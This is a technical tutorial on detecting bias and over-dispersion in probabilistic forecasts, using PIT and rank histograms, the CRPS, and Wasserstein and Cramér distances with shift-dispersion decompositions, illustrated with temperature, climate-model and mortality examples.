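# Detecting bias and over-dispersion in probabilistic forecasts with distances between distributions

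## What bias and over-dispersion are, and how histograms and distances show them

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or next year's inflation rate. Together, these probabilities form the predictive distribution, written F. Some forecasters give F as a formula, such as a normal distribution with mean 21 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Weather centres usually run a model many times from slightly different starting points and issue the results as an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes (the members) that are treated as equally likely.

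Suppose a forecaster issues such a distribution every morning and reads one number off a thermometer every evening. Upward bias means that the distributions lie systematically above the outcomes, so that well over half of the outcomes fall below the forecast median. Downward bias is the reverse. Over-dispersion means that the distributions are systematically wider than the outcomes warrant. It can be seen in a central interval, which is the range between two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 50%. The central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile and should contain 80% of the outcomes. If it contains 97%, the forecaster could have issued narrower distributions. Under-dispersion means that the distributions are too narrow.

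Bias and over-dispersion are systematic errors, so a single day can't establish either. Suppose the forecast is the normal curve above and the evening brings 17.5 °C. The forecast gave a probability of only 4% to a value that low. An upward bias would explain the miss, but so would a distribution that is too narrow, or chance, since even a forecaster with perfect distributions sees a result like this on one day in 25. Over-dispersion is even harder to detect, because a single outcome has no spread to compare with the forecast's. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, therefore insist on an archive of forecasts with their outcomes and doubt that anyone can usefully evaluate one forecast alone. The underlying obstacle is that the record holds only one draw from each day's true distribution. Nobody ever observes the distribution itself, even afterwards, as Diebold, Gunther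 and Tay (1998) pointed out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*.

### Building the histograms

The probability integral transform (PIT) puts the outcomes from all the days on a common scale. A forecast's cumulative distribution function F gives the probability F(x) of an outcome at or below x. The day's PIT value is F evaluated at the actual outcome, which is 0.04 in the example. If the outcomes come from the forecast distributions, a tenth of them fall below the forecast's 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. This holds for distributions of any shape, even if they change from day to day. The PIT values of a calibrated forecaster therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from sampling noise.

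The counterpart for an ensemble is the rank histogram. The observation's rank is one plus the number of members below it, so with K members there are K + 1 possible ranks. If the observation and the members all come from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes the observation from another member, so every rank is equally likely.

Here are ten invented days with a four-member ensemble. The PIT column uses a normal curve with the ensemble's mean and a standard deviation of 2 °C in place of the four members.

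| Day | Members, sorted (°C) | Observed (°C) | Members below | Rank | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 20, 21, 23 | 17.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 19, 21, 22, 25 | 20.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20, 22, 23, 24 | 22.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 17, 19, 21, 22 | 16.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 16, 18, 19, 21 | 17.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 18, 19, 22, 23 | 15.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 21, 22, 24, 26 | 25.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.87 |
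| 8 | 20, 21, 23, 25 | 19.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 19, 20, 21, 24 | 20.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 17, 20, 22, 23 | 18.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.16 |

The five ranks contain 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 observations, where a flat histogram would have two in each. The five PIT bins, each 0.2 wide, contain 5, 2, 2, 0 and 1 values. Both histograms slope down from left to right because the members average 21.0 °C and the observations average 19.4 °C.

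Ten days are too few to show that any forecaster is at fault, though. The usual chi-square test divides the squared gap between each bin's actual and expected count by the expected count, then sums the results. The rank histogram scores 5, while a forecast whose true five-bin histogram is flat would score above about 9.5 by chance one time in twenty. A hundred days in the same proportions would score 50. The test also assumes that the days are independent, which is rarely true of weather. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, only the worst of four imperfect forecasting methods could be detected by eye from 1,000 pairs of forecast and observation. With a million pairs, the faults of two more became visible.

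A test that rejects uniformity also doesn't show the forecaster what to fix. Diebold and colleagues preferred histograms to tests alone because a histogram's shape can suggest what is wrong with the forecast.

### Reading the shapes

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the standard histogram shapes with observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forecasts with either the wrong mean or the wrong standard deviation. The following are the shares of observations in each bin of a ten-bin PIT histogram, calculated from the normal distribution for their settings.

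| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Two middle tenths together | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% | Slopes down to the right |
| Standard deviation 0.75 | 16.8% | 15.1% | 16.8% | U |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 38.8% | 0.5% | Dome |

An upward-biased forecast produces a histogram that is high on the left, which can be confusing. The slope runs this way because the horizontal axis shows the rank of the observation among the forecast values. When those values are too high, the observation often falls below most of them and gets a low rank. Forecasts that are too low give it a high rank more often, as training material from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, illustrates for an ensemble with a low bias.

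The observation often falls outside the range of a narrow ensemble, on one side or the other, so the two outer ranks fill up and the histogram is U-shaped. A wide ensemble's range nearly always contains the observation, so the middle ranks fill up, the outer ones stay almost empty, and the histogram is dome-shaped.

The same histogram shows coverage as the share of observations in the central bins. In the table, the central 80% interval contains 99% of observations when the forecast is too wide, 66% when it is too narrow, and 75% when it has the right width but the wrong mean. Low coverage can therefore result from either bias or under-dispersion, and the slope of the histogram can distinguish the two.

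Some histogram shapes have more than one cause. Ties are a well-known problem with rainfall, because many forecasts and observations are exactly zero. *RainAtlas* (2026), which presents a dataset for adding local detail to coarse rainfall fields, explains that if the rank counts only members strictly below the observation, every dry observation that ties with dry members falls into the first rank. This produces an L-shaped histogram, just as a real over-estimate of rainfall does. Breaking ties at random removes the artefact. Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U-shape can also come from conditional bias, with forecasts too high in some circumstances and too low in others, and that even a flat histogram can come from unreliable forecasts.

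### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A histogram of ranks discards the units, so an observation below every ensemble member counts the same whether it misses by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees. Distances between distributions keep the units. Defining them takes two functions, the cumulative distribution function and the quantile function. The cumulative distribution function is F(x) for the forecast and G(x) for the observations, where G(x) is the share of observations at or below x. The quantile function inverts it, so F⁻¹(τ) is the lowest value at which F reaches the probability τ.

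One small example illustrates all the formulas. The observations are 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C, and the forecast values are 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C.

The area metric is the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$\mathrm{AM}(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx$$

Cutting the same area into horizontal slices instead of vertical ones turns it into an integral over the quantile functions:

$$\mathrm{AM}(F,G)=\int_0^1|F^{-1}(\tau)-G^{-1}(\tau)|\,d\tau$$

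This second form is easier to interpret because it is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. Here each forecast value is 2 °C higher than the observation of the same rank, so the area metric is 2 °C.

The Wasserstein distance of order p raises the gaps to a power before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$W_p(F,G)=\left(\int_0^1|F^{-1}(\tau)-G^{-1}(\tau)|^p\,d\tau\right)^{1/p}$$

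With p = 1, this is the area metric. A larger p gives more weight to the largest gaps between quantiles, which are often in the tails. All the gaps in the example are equal, so the distance is 2 °C for every p. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) omits the final root, so its values for p = 2 are in squared units.

The Cramér distance squares the vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

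$$\mathrm{CD}(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

At each threshold x, the distance compares the forecast probability of a temperature at or below x with the share of observations at or below x, and it adds up the squared differences over all thresholds. Probabilities have no unit, so the result is still in degrees. In the example, the curves differ by 0.25 over two of the one-degree steps and by 0.5 over three, which gives 0.875 °C.

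When G shrinks to a single observed value y, the Cramér distance becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the standard score for a forecast with one outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx=\mathrm{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|X-X'|$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 from y upwards and 0 below it, and X and X′ are two independent draws from F. The CRPS is the average distance from the forecast values to the observation, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. On day 1 of the table, the members lie 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5 °C from the observation, 3 °C on average. Two random draws from the ensemble, which may pick the same member twice, differ by 2 °C on average, so the CRPS is 3 − 2/2 = 2 °C. For a forecast that is a single value, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the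 absolute error.

The subtraction makes the CRPS proper. A score or distance is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The area metric between a forecast and a single observation is the first term alone, and a forecaster can minimise its expected value by putting all probability on the median. Using it to judge daily forecasts would therefore reward under-dispersion. Bröcker and Smith found the same defect in the mean square error of a whole distribution, which favours a forecast with the right mean and almost no spread. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note that the Cramér distance is also proper for any number of independent observations, which few other distances are known to be.

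### Each forecast with its own outcome, or everything in one pool

Forecasters can use these tools for paired or pooled comparisons, and the same result means different things in each. A paired comparison matches each forecast with its own outcome, such as Monday's ensemble with Monday's temperature. The table of ten days works this way, and so does a CRPS averaged over days. A pooled comparison compares all forecast values with all observed values, ignoring which day each came from. For the ten days, it would compare 40 member values with 10 observations.

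Pooling is the natural choice for climate models because a climate simulation aims to reproduce the statistics of the weather over decades, not to forecast the weather on particular dates. Thorarinsdottir and co-authors make this kind of comparison in *Using Proper Divergence Functions to Evaluate Climate Models* (2013), measuring distances between the distribution of model output and the distribution of observed data.

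A pooled comparison tests marginal calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe this as the equality of forecast climate and actual climate: the average of all the forecast distribution functions should match the distribution function of all the observations. This is a weaker requirement than auto-calibration, the strongest notion in the field, which requires that among all occasions with the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, illustrate the difference with an example that covers nearly every ensemble in use. If each ensemble consists of a few members, say four, drawn at random from the true distribution, the forecasts are marginally calibrated. They are not auto-calibrated, because each forecast implies that the outcome must equal one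 of four values, and it almost never does.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two situations. Each day has a mean μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Over many days, the observations have mean 0 and variance 2. The table lists five of the paper's forecasters, with the pooled variances and PIT shares that follow from each forecaster's definition.

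| Forecaster | Forecast on a day with true mean μ | Variance of pooled forecasts (observations: 2) | Observations in each outer tenth of the PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Mean μ, variance 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Climatological | Mean 0, variance 2, every day | 2 | 10% |
| Sign-biased | Mean −μ, variance 1 | 2 | 28% |
| Mean-biased | Mean μ + 1 or μ − 1 at random, variance 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Unfocused | Half the ideal forecast, half the mean-biased one | 2.5 | 10% |

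The sign-biased forecaster predicts cold on warm days and warm on cold days. Its pooled forecasts have the same distribution as the pooled observations, so every distance between the two pools is zero. Only the paired histogram shows the error.

The mean-biased forecaster's forecasts each have exactly the right width but are centered one unit too high or too low. These errors spread out the pooled forecast values, so the pooled comparison shows over-dispersion. In the paired histogram, the same errors send observations to both ends, and the resulting U-shape suggests under-dispersion. Narrowing the forecasts because of the pooled result would make the paired result worse. Over-dispersion in a pooled comparison describes the whole collection of forecast values and doesn't show that any individual forecast is too wide.

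The unfocused forecaster is the opposite of the sign-biased one: its PIT histogram is flat, but its pooled distribution is too wide. The climatological forecaster passes both checks even though it uses no information about the day ahead. The CRPS can reveal this weakness because it scores each forecast against its own outcome, and it also gives lower (better) scores to narrow distributions when the outcomes justify them. Over 10,000 simulated days, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological.

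A PIT histogram does not always pair each observation with its own forecast. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) computed PIT values for climate models from one distribution per grid point, pooled over all months, members and models, instead of a separate distribution for each month. When the forecast distribution never changes, a flat PIT histogram is equivalent to marginal calibration, so their histograms test only the models' climate. They had also removed each model's long-term mean, which eliminates the average bias, so the histograms mostly test spread.

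They measured spread by the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12 for a flat histogram, smaller for a dome and larger for a U. (One sentence of the paper has the inequality backwards, but its measure, the logarithm of 12 times the variance, is correctly positive for under-dispersion.) Compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, the ensemble of conventional physics-based models was over-dispersed and the ensemble of AI models was under-dispersed. The conventional ensemble is wider partly because its models disagree more. For monthly near-surface temperatures over land, the variance between models was 2.18 K² for the five conventional models and 0.73 K² for the five AI models. A pool of models that err in different directions is wide for much the same reason as the mean-biased forecaster's pool.

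### Equal distances, different faults

A distance gives only the size of the mismatch between forecast and observations, while the shape of a histogram also suggests what the fault is. For example, a second forecast for the observations of 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C might have the values 15, 18, 21 and 24 °C. Its mean of 19.5 °C matches that of the observations, so it has no bias in the mean, but its values are three times as far apart. The quantile gaps are 3, 1, 1 and 3 °C, so the area metric, which is their average, is 2 °C. The earlier forecast, which is only too high, is the same distance from the observations as this one, which is only too wide.

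The other distances break the tie in opposite directions. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is 2 °C for the high forecast and 2.24 °C for the wide one, while the Cramér distance is 0.875 °C for the high forecast and 0.5 °C for the wide one. Resin and colleagues derive the same tendency for normal distributions, where the Cramér distance gives differences in spread less weight than the area metric does, and Wasserstein distances of higher order give them more. The choice of distance can therefore decide which forecast looks better, but the forecaster can't tell from any of the six numbers whether to lower the forecasts or narrow them. To find out, the forecaster has to divide the distance itself into a part for location and a part for spread, each with a sign.

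## Two normal distributions: how a distance splits into shift and spread

A central interval shows both location and spread. If the forecast's 50% interval sits higher than the interval that holds the middle half of the observations, the forecast is too high, and if it is longer, the forecast is too wide. Resin and colleagues base their decomposition on this comparison, repeated at every coverage from 0 to 100%. Their leading example compares a normal forecast F, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, to a normal reference G, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecast is one unit too high and twice as wide as it should be. The area metric between F and G is 1.167, which the decomposition splits into a part for shift and a part for spread.

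### Comparing intervals at one coverage

Let z be the number for which a standard normal variable falls between −z and z with probability α. At coverage α, the central interval of G runs from −z to z, and that of F runs from 1 − 2z to 1 + 2z. The lower gap L is the lower end of F's interval minus the lower end of G's, and the upper gap U is the same difference between the upper ends. In the example, L = 1 − z and U = 1 + z.

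| Coverage | Interval of G | Interval of F | L | U | Position | Shift part | Dispersion part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.49 to 1.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Disjoint | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| 50% | −0.67 to 0.67 | −0.35 to 2.35 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Overlapping | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 80% | −1.28 to 1.28 | −1.56 to 3.56 | −0.28 | 2.28 | Nested | 0 | 2.56 |

The total mismatch at each coverage is |L| + |U|. At 50% coverage, both ends of the forecast interval are too high. Sliding it down by the smaller gap, 0.33, would be just enough to make it contain the reference interval. A slide moves both ends, so the shift part is twice the smaller gap. The rest of the mismatch is the difference in length between the two intervals, and this is the dispersion part. The same rule works at 20% coverage, where the intervals don't touch. At 80%, the reference interval already lies inside the forecast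 interval, so no slide is needed and the whole mismatch counts as dispersion. For this pair, the intervals are disjoint below about 26% coverage, partly overlap from there to 68%, and are nested above that.

### Adding up over all coverages

Averaging over all coverages gives the four components of the area metric. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Shift}_+=\int_0^1[\min(L,U)]_+\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{Shift}_-=\int_0^1[\min(-L,-U)]_+\,d\alpha$$

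$$\mathrm{Disp}_+=\tfrac12\int_0^1[U-L]_+\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{Disp}_-=\tfrac12\int_0^1[L-U]_+\,d\alpha$$

U − L is the length of F's interval minus the length of G's. The factor ½ is included because each coverage involves two quantiles, and it cancels the doubling in the shift components.

The components add up exactly to the area metric because their parts add up to |L| + |U| at every coverage. If L and U have the same sign, |L| + |U| is twice the smaller gap plus the difference between the gaps. If they have opposite signs, it is the distance between L and U.

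For the two normal distributions, the integrals over α can be computed as means, because z has the same distribution as |Z|, where Z is standard normal, when α is uniform on [0, 1]. U − L is 2z, so the plus dispersion component is the mean of |Z|, which is √(2/π) or 0.798. The smaller gap is 1 − z, so the plus shift component is the mean of 1 − |Z| with negative values set to zero, which is 0.369. Both minus components are zero, so the total is 1.167, and dispersion makes up 68% of it.

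For any two normal distributions, let m be the absolute difference between the means and s the absolute difference between the standard deviations. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function, the nonzero components are

$$\mathrm{Disp}=2s\,\varphi(0),\qquad \mathrm{Shift}=m\big(2\Phi(m/s)-1\big)-2s\big(\varphi(0)-\varphi(m/s)\big)$$

If the standard deviations are equal, the dispersion component vanishes and the shift component is m.

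The decomposition also distinguishes the two small forecasts that were equally far from the observations of 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C. The forecast of 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C has a plus shift component of 2 °C and no dispersion component, while the forecast of 15, 18, 21 and 24 °C has a plus dispersion component of 2 °C and no shift component.

### What a share of 68% means for a correction

For symmetric distributions like these, the shift component is how much the area metric would fall if the forecaster removed the bias and left the width alone, not the size of the bias itself. The forecast mean is 1 unit too high, and moving the forecast down by 1 unit would reduce the area metric from 1.167 to 0.798. The shift component is therefore 0.369, and the dispersion component is the remaining 0.798.

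The dispersion component has no matching interpretation. Dispersion makes up 68% of the total, but correcting only the width would reduce the area metric by just 14%, from 1.167 to 1. This is because when a forecast is both too high and too wide, the excess width pulls its lower quantiles back towards the right values, so narrowing it exposes more of the bias.

In real data too, the shift component can be smaller than the difference in means. *On the Relationship Between the Wasserstein Distance and Differences in Life Expectancy* (Sauerberg, 2026) applied the decomposition to ages at death in Germany in 1990 and 2019. The area metric was 5.85 years, the same as the rise in life expectancy, which is the mean age at death. The two measures agree whenever the cumulative curves don't cross, and these curves didn't cross because a larger share of people survived to every age in 2019. But the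 shift component was 4.64 years, and the other 1.20 years counted as dispersion. To measure bias, it is therefore better to report the difference in means or medians alongside the components.

### The same pair as a PIT histogram

Suppose the forecaster issues F every day and every observation is an independent draw from G. Because the forecast never changes, the paired and pooled comparisons test the same thing, and the histogram should lead to the same diagnosis as the distance. From lowest to highest, the ten PIT bins hold 5.9, 18.8, 23.3, 20.9, 15.2, 9.3, 4.6, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.02% of the observations. The histogram is dome-shaped, as expected for a forecast that is too wide, but the forecast's upward bias shifts its peak to the third bin. The PIT values have a mean of 0.33 instead of 0.5, and their variance is about a third of the 1/12 expected for a flat histogram. The central 80% interval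 contains 94% of the observations, and nearly all the others fall below it.

Both methods therefore detect an upward bias and over-dispersion, but coverage combines the effects of the two faults. With a forecast mean of 1.72 instead of 1, the 80% interval would contain exactly 80% of the observations, and a forecaster who looked only at coverage would not notice that the distribution was twice as wide as it should be. With a mean of 3, coverage would drop to 33%, as if the forecast were too narrow. The dispersion component of the area metric is 0.798 in all these cases. A full histogram would also reveal the problem, because nearly all the misses would be on one side, but the width is hard to judge from a histogram once most observations are in the lowest bins.

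### The Cramér distance compares intervals at different coverages

The area metric pairs each quantile of F with the quantile of G at the same level. The Cramér distance is defined by squared differences in probability, which can't be matched up in this way. Resin and colleagues therefore derive a new expression for it in terms of quantiles:

$$\mathrm{CD}(F,G)=2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\chi(\tau,\xi)\,\big|F^{-1}(\tau)-G^{-1}(\xi)\big|\,d\tau\,d\xi$$

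The factor χ is 1 if the two quantiles are in the opposite order to their levels, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the 30% quantile of F is −0.05 and the 40% quantile of G is −0.25. If the distributions were the same, the 30% quantile would be lower. Here it is higher by 0.20, so this pair contributes to the distance.

The decomposition then compares every central interval of F with every central interval of G. Let [a₁, a₂] be F's interval at coverage α and [b₁, b₂] be G's interval at coverage β. The plus components are

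$$\mathrm{Shift}_+=\tfrac12\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\Big([\min(a_1-b_1,\,a_2-b_2)]_++[a_1-b_2]_+\Big)d\alpha\,d\beta$$

$$\mathrm{Disp}_+=\tfrac12\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^{\beta}\big[(a_2-a_1)-(b_2-b_1)\big]_+\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Exchanging F and G gives the minus components. The inner integral for dispersion stops at β because a longer interval is evidence of a wider distribution only if its coverage is no greater. For example, F's 30% interval runs from 0.23 to 1.77 and is 0.49 longer than G's 40% interval, which runs from −0.52 to 0.52. F's 50% interval is longer still, but it isn't counted because intervals with more coverage are naturally longer. The shift component needs no such limit because the central intervals of a single distribution always lie inside one another, whatever their coverages, so any sideways displacement shows that F and G differ. The second term in the shift formula adds to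 the shift component when the two intervals don't touch.

The closed forms for normal distributions use r, the square root of the sum of the two variances:

$$\mathrm{Disp}=2r\,\varphi(0)-\sqrt2\,\varphi(0)(\sigma_F+\sigma_G),\qquad \mathrm{Shift}=m\big(2\Phi(m/r)-1\big)-2r\big(\varphi(0)-\varphi(m/r)\big)$$

The paper's shift formula has τ where it should have r. In the example, r is √5. The shift component is 0.175 and the dispersion component is 0.092, which add up to a Cramér distance of 0.267. Dispersion makes up 34% of the Cramér distance, half its share of the area metric.

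The masking is also stronger here. Removing only the bias would reduce the Cramér distance from 0.267 to 0.092. Correcting only the width would raise it to 0.271, while narrowing the forecast halfway, to a standard deviation of 1.5, would lower it to 0.244. A forecaster judged by this distance therefore has little to gain from narrowing the forecast while the bias remains.

### How much weight each distance gives to spread

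The formulas extend to Wasserstein distances of higher order p if we raise L and U to the power p and keep their signs. The table again omits the final root for orders 2 and 3.

| Distance for the example | Total | Shift | Dispersion | Dispersion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér distance | 0.267 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 34% |
| Area metric | 1.167 | 0.369 | 0.798 | 68% |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 2.000 | 0.254 | 1.746 | 87% |
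| Wasserstein, order 3 | 4.183 | 0.193 | 3.989 | 95% |

The same two distributions appear to differ mainly in location or almost entirely in spread, depending on the distance used. The dispersion share grows from each row to the next, a tendency Resin and colleagues derived for normal distributions. They prove that if both distributions are symmetric, the share never falls as the order of the Wasserstein distance rises.

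Neither result holds for all distributions. For one asymmetric pair of distributions, each with only two possible values, the dispersion share falls from 44% at order 1 to 38% at order 3. For a symmetric pair with much of the probability concentrated at both ends, dispersion makes up about 90% of the Cramér distance and 80% of the area metric. The authors consider such cases rare in practice and conjecture that the result for the Cramér distance extends to distributions with a single peak.

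The weighting is easier to see in forecasts with only one fault. Suppose the reference has standard deviation 1, one forecast has a mean that is off by 0.1, and another has a standard deviation that is off by 0.1. From the closed forms, the error in spread counts about half as much as the bias in the Cramér distance, 0.8 times as much in the area metric, the same at order 2, and 1.6 times as much at order 3. A small dispersion component in a Cramér distance is therefore weak evidence that the spread is right. Shares can be compared between forecasts only if they are computed with the same distance.

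### What the decomposition guarantees

For all the distances, exchanging forecast and reference turns every plus component into the corresponding minus component. For the area metric and the Cramér distance, moving the whole forecast up or down leaves the dispersion components unchanged, whatever the shapes of the distributions.

Wasserstein distances of higher order lack this second property. If the forecast in the example had the right mean, its dispersion component at order 2 would be 1. With the mean 1 unit too high, the component is 1.746, although the width is the same. This happens because the bias adds to the upper gap and subtracts from the lower one, which changes their squares by unequal amounts. Part of the effect of the bias ends up in the dispersion component, so orders above 1 are a poor choice for separating the two faults in this way.

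Resin and colleagues show that their rule for dividing the area metric is the only one that meets a short list of requirements within a location-scale family, a set of distributions that differ only by moving and stretching, such as all normal distributions. The rule must have the exchange property and leave dispersion unchanged when the forecast moves. It must also indicate greater dispersion exactly when the forecast is more stretched than the other distribution, and an upward shift exactly when the forecast's median is higher.

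Only one rule remains, because the dispersion component can be found by moving the forecast until the medians coincide. The shift is then zero, so the whole remaining distance is dispersion. Moving the forecast doesn't change the dispersion component, so the original distance contains the same amount of dispersion, and the rest of it is shift. For the Cramér distance, the proof also needs the distributions to be symmetric. There is no such proof for higher orders, because they lack the property it depends on.

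The components also correspond to ways of ranking distributions. For all the distances, if the quantile functions are continuous, the minus dispersion component is zero exactly when every central interval of F is at least as long as the matching interval of G. This ordering is known as the weak dispersive or quantile spread order. If each quantile of F is at least as high as the matching quantile of G, F is called stochastically larger than G, and the minus shift component is zero for every distance. The converse fails in the normal example, where the minus shift component is zero even though the lowest 16% of the forecast's quantiles lie below the reference's.

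### Pairs that divide in unexpected ways

At any single coverage, at most one shift part and one dispersion part can be positive, but opposite components can both be positive over all coverages. Resin and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast that is uniform between −1.6 and 1.6 and a standard normal reference. The plus and minus dispersion components are 0.065 and 0.063. The forecast's 50% interval is too long, at 1.60 against 1.35 for the reference, and its 95% interval is too short, at 3.04 against 3.92. The lengths match at a coverage of almost exactly 80%, so a forecaster who checked only the 80% interval would not detect either error.

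A PIT histogram also shows both faults here. The two middle bins each hold 12.6% of the observations, and the share falls to 6.8% in the second and ninth bins, then rises to 10% in the outermost ones. The high middle is typical of a forecast that is too wide, and the raised ends are typical of one that is too narrow. It is better to report the plus and minus components separately, because subtracting the minus component from the plus component to get a single figure for spread would hide the problem.

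The Cramér distance can have a shift component even when two skewed distributions share a median and differ only in scale. In one such pair, the first distribution spreads half its probability evenly from −5 to 0, a third from 0 to 1 and a sixth from 1 to 5. The second has the same shape stretched to twice the width around the shared median of 0. The area metric of 1.917 consists entirely of dispersion, as expected, but the Cramér distance has a shift component of 0.033 and a dispersion component of 0.232. The shift component arises from comparisons between intervals with different coverages. For instance, the narrower distribution's 90% interval runs from −4.5 to 3.8 and the wider one's 50% interval runs from −5 to 1.5, so the first interval is higher at both ends.

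This shift is understandable because stretching a skewed distribution around its median also moves its mean. The two means are −0.58 and −1.17, so the pair differs in location if location means the mean, but not if it means the median. In this family, the area metric's shift component follows the median.

The opposite problem can occur with the area metric. Resin and colleagues compare a uniform forecast between −2 and 2 with a reference that has half its probability spread evenly between −2 and 0 and the other half spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lower halves are identical, but the forecast's upper half extends too far up. Half of the forecast quantiles are above their counterparts and none are below, so the forecast mean is too high, by 0.25. The area metric is also 0.25, but all of it is dispersion, because the lower ends of the intervals coincide and no interval needs to slide. The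 Cramér distance splits equally, with 0.021 each for shift and dispersion. A shift component of zero in the area metric therefore doesn't prove that the forecast mean is unbiased.

### The older split into mean, standard deviation and shape

An older method works with summary statistics instead of intervals. It applies only to the squared Wasserstein distance of order 2, which it divides into three terms:

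$$W_2^2(F,G)=(\mu_F-\mu_G)^2+(\sigma_F-\sigma_G)^2+2\sigma_F\sigma_G(1-\rho)$$

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between matching quantiles of the two distributions. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, trace the formula to Irpino and Romano and give a short proof. Subtracting each distribution's mean separates the squared difference in means from the average squared difference between the centred quantiles. Expanding that second square gives σ_F² + σ_G² − 2ρσ_Fσ_G, which is the sum of the last two terms. The third term is zero only if one distribution is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so it measures a difference in shape.

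For the two normal distributions, the older split gives 1 for the difference in means, 1 for the difference in standard deviations and 0 for shape. The interval method divides the same total of 2 into 13% shift and 87% dispersion. The older split is easier to act on here, because each term is the amount by which correcting that fault would reduce the total, regardless of which fault is corrected first.

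In *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, Sauerberg (2026) used the interval method for the area metric and the older method for the squared distance of order 2, both on the same data.

| Ages at death compared | Women in Japan and the United States, 2019 | England & Wales and Iceland, 1849 |
|---|---|---|
| Area metric (years) | 5.84 | 6.20 |
| Shift component | 3.44 | 0.27 |
| Dispersion component | 2.39 | 5.93 |
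| Squared distance, order 2 (squared years) | 44.62 | 64.19 |
| Term for the means | 34.07 | 0.00 |
| Term for the standard deviations | 8.54 | 29.76 |
| Term for shape | 2.01 | 34.43 |

Sauerberg warns against comparing the results term by term, since one set is in years and the other is in squared years, which gives large gaps more weight. Under both methods, location accounts for most of the difference between Japan and the United States, with shares of 59% and 76%. For changes within countries, the average shift share rose between 1960–1980 and 2000–2019, from about half to 78% for women and from 43% to 81% for men. The mean's share of the squared distance also rose.

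The interval method can't detect differences in shape, as the comparison of England & Wales with Iceland shows. In 1849, life expectancy was almost the same in the two populations, but Iceland had much higher mortality among infants and young children and lower mortality from mid-life onwards. The interval method attributes 96% of the difference to dispersion. The older split attributes more than half of it to shape, which fits the known pattern of deaths. Resin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no term for shape, so skewness or heavy tails end up in the shift and dispersion components without any clear rule. However, they regard the comparison of summary statistics as superficial and note that it isn't available for most of the distances.

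The uniform forecast partly supports both sides. Its standard deviation is 0.92 and the reference's is 1, so under the older split it is slightly too narrow. That difference in spread contributes only 0.006 to the squared distance, and the split attributes the other 0.042 to shape. This correctly identifies a difference in shape but omits the practical detail that the central intervals are too long up to 80% coverage and too short beyond it.

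### A diagram of the older split

*Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (Yang and Chen, 2026) plots this split for many models at once. Each model is a point whose height is its mean minus the reference mean. Its horizontal distance from the centre is the order-2 Wasserstein distance that remains after removing both means. The point goes on the right if the model has a larger standard deviation than the reference and on the left if it has a smaller one. A perfect model sits at the centre, and a model's distance from the centre is normally its full order-2 Wasserstein distance from the reference. The forecast from the normal example would be one unit up and one unit to the right. The related diagram by Chen and colleagues shows the standard deviation and the quantile correlation but leaves out the difference in means, so it can't show bias.

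Yang and Chen used their diagram to compare ten distributions fitted to 96,432 hourly wind speeds from a tower near Boulder, Colorado. All ten had errors in the mean of at most 0.08 m/s, but their Wasserstein distances from the data ranged from 0.10 to 1.09 m/s. The distribution that ranked first by bias, with an error in the mean of 0.001 m/s, had twice the Wasserstein distance of the best fit.

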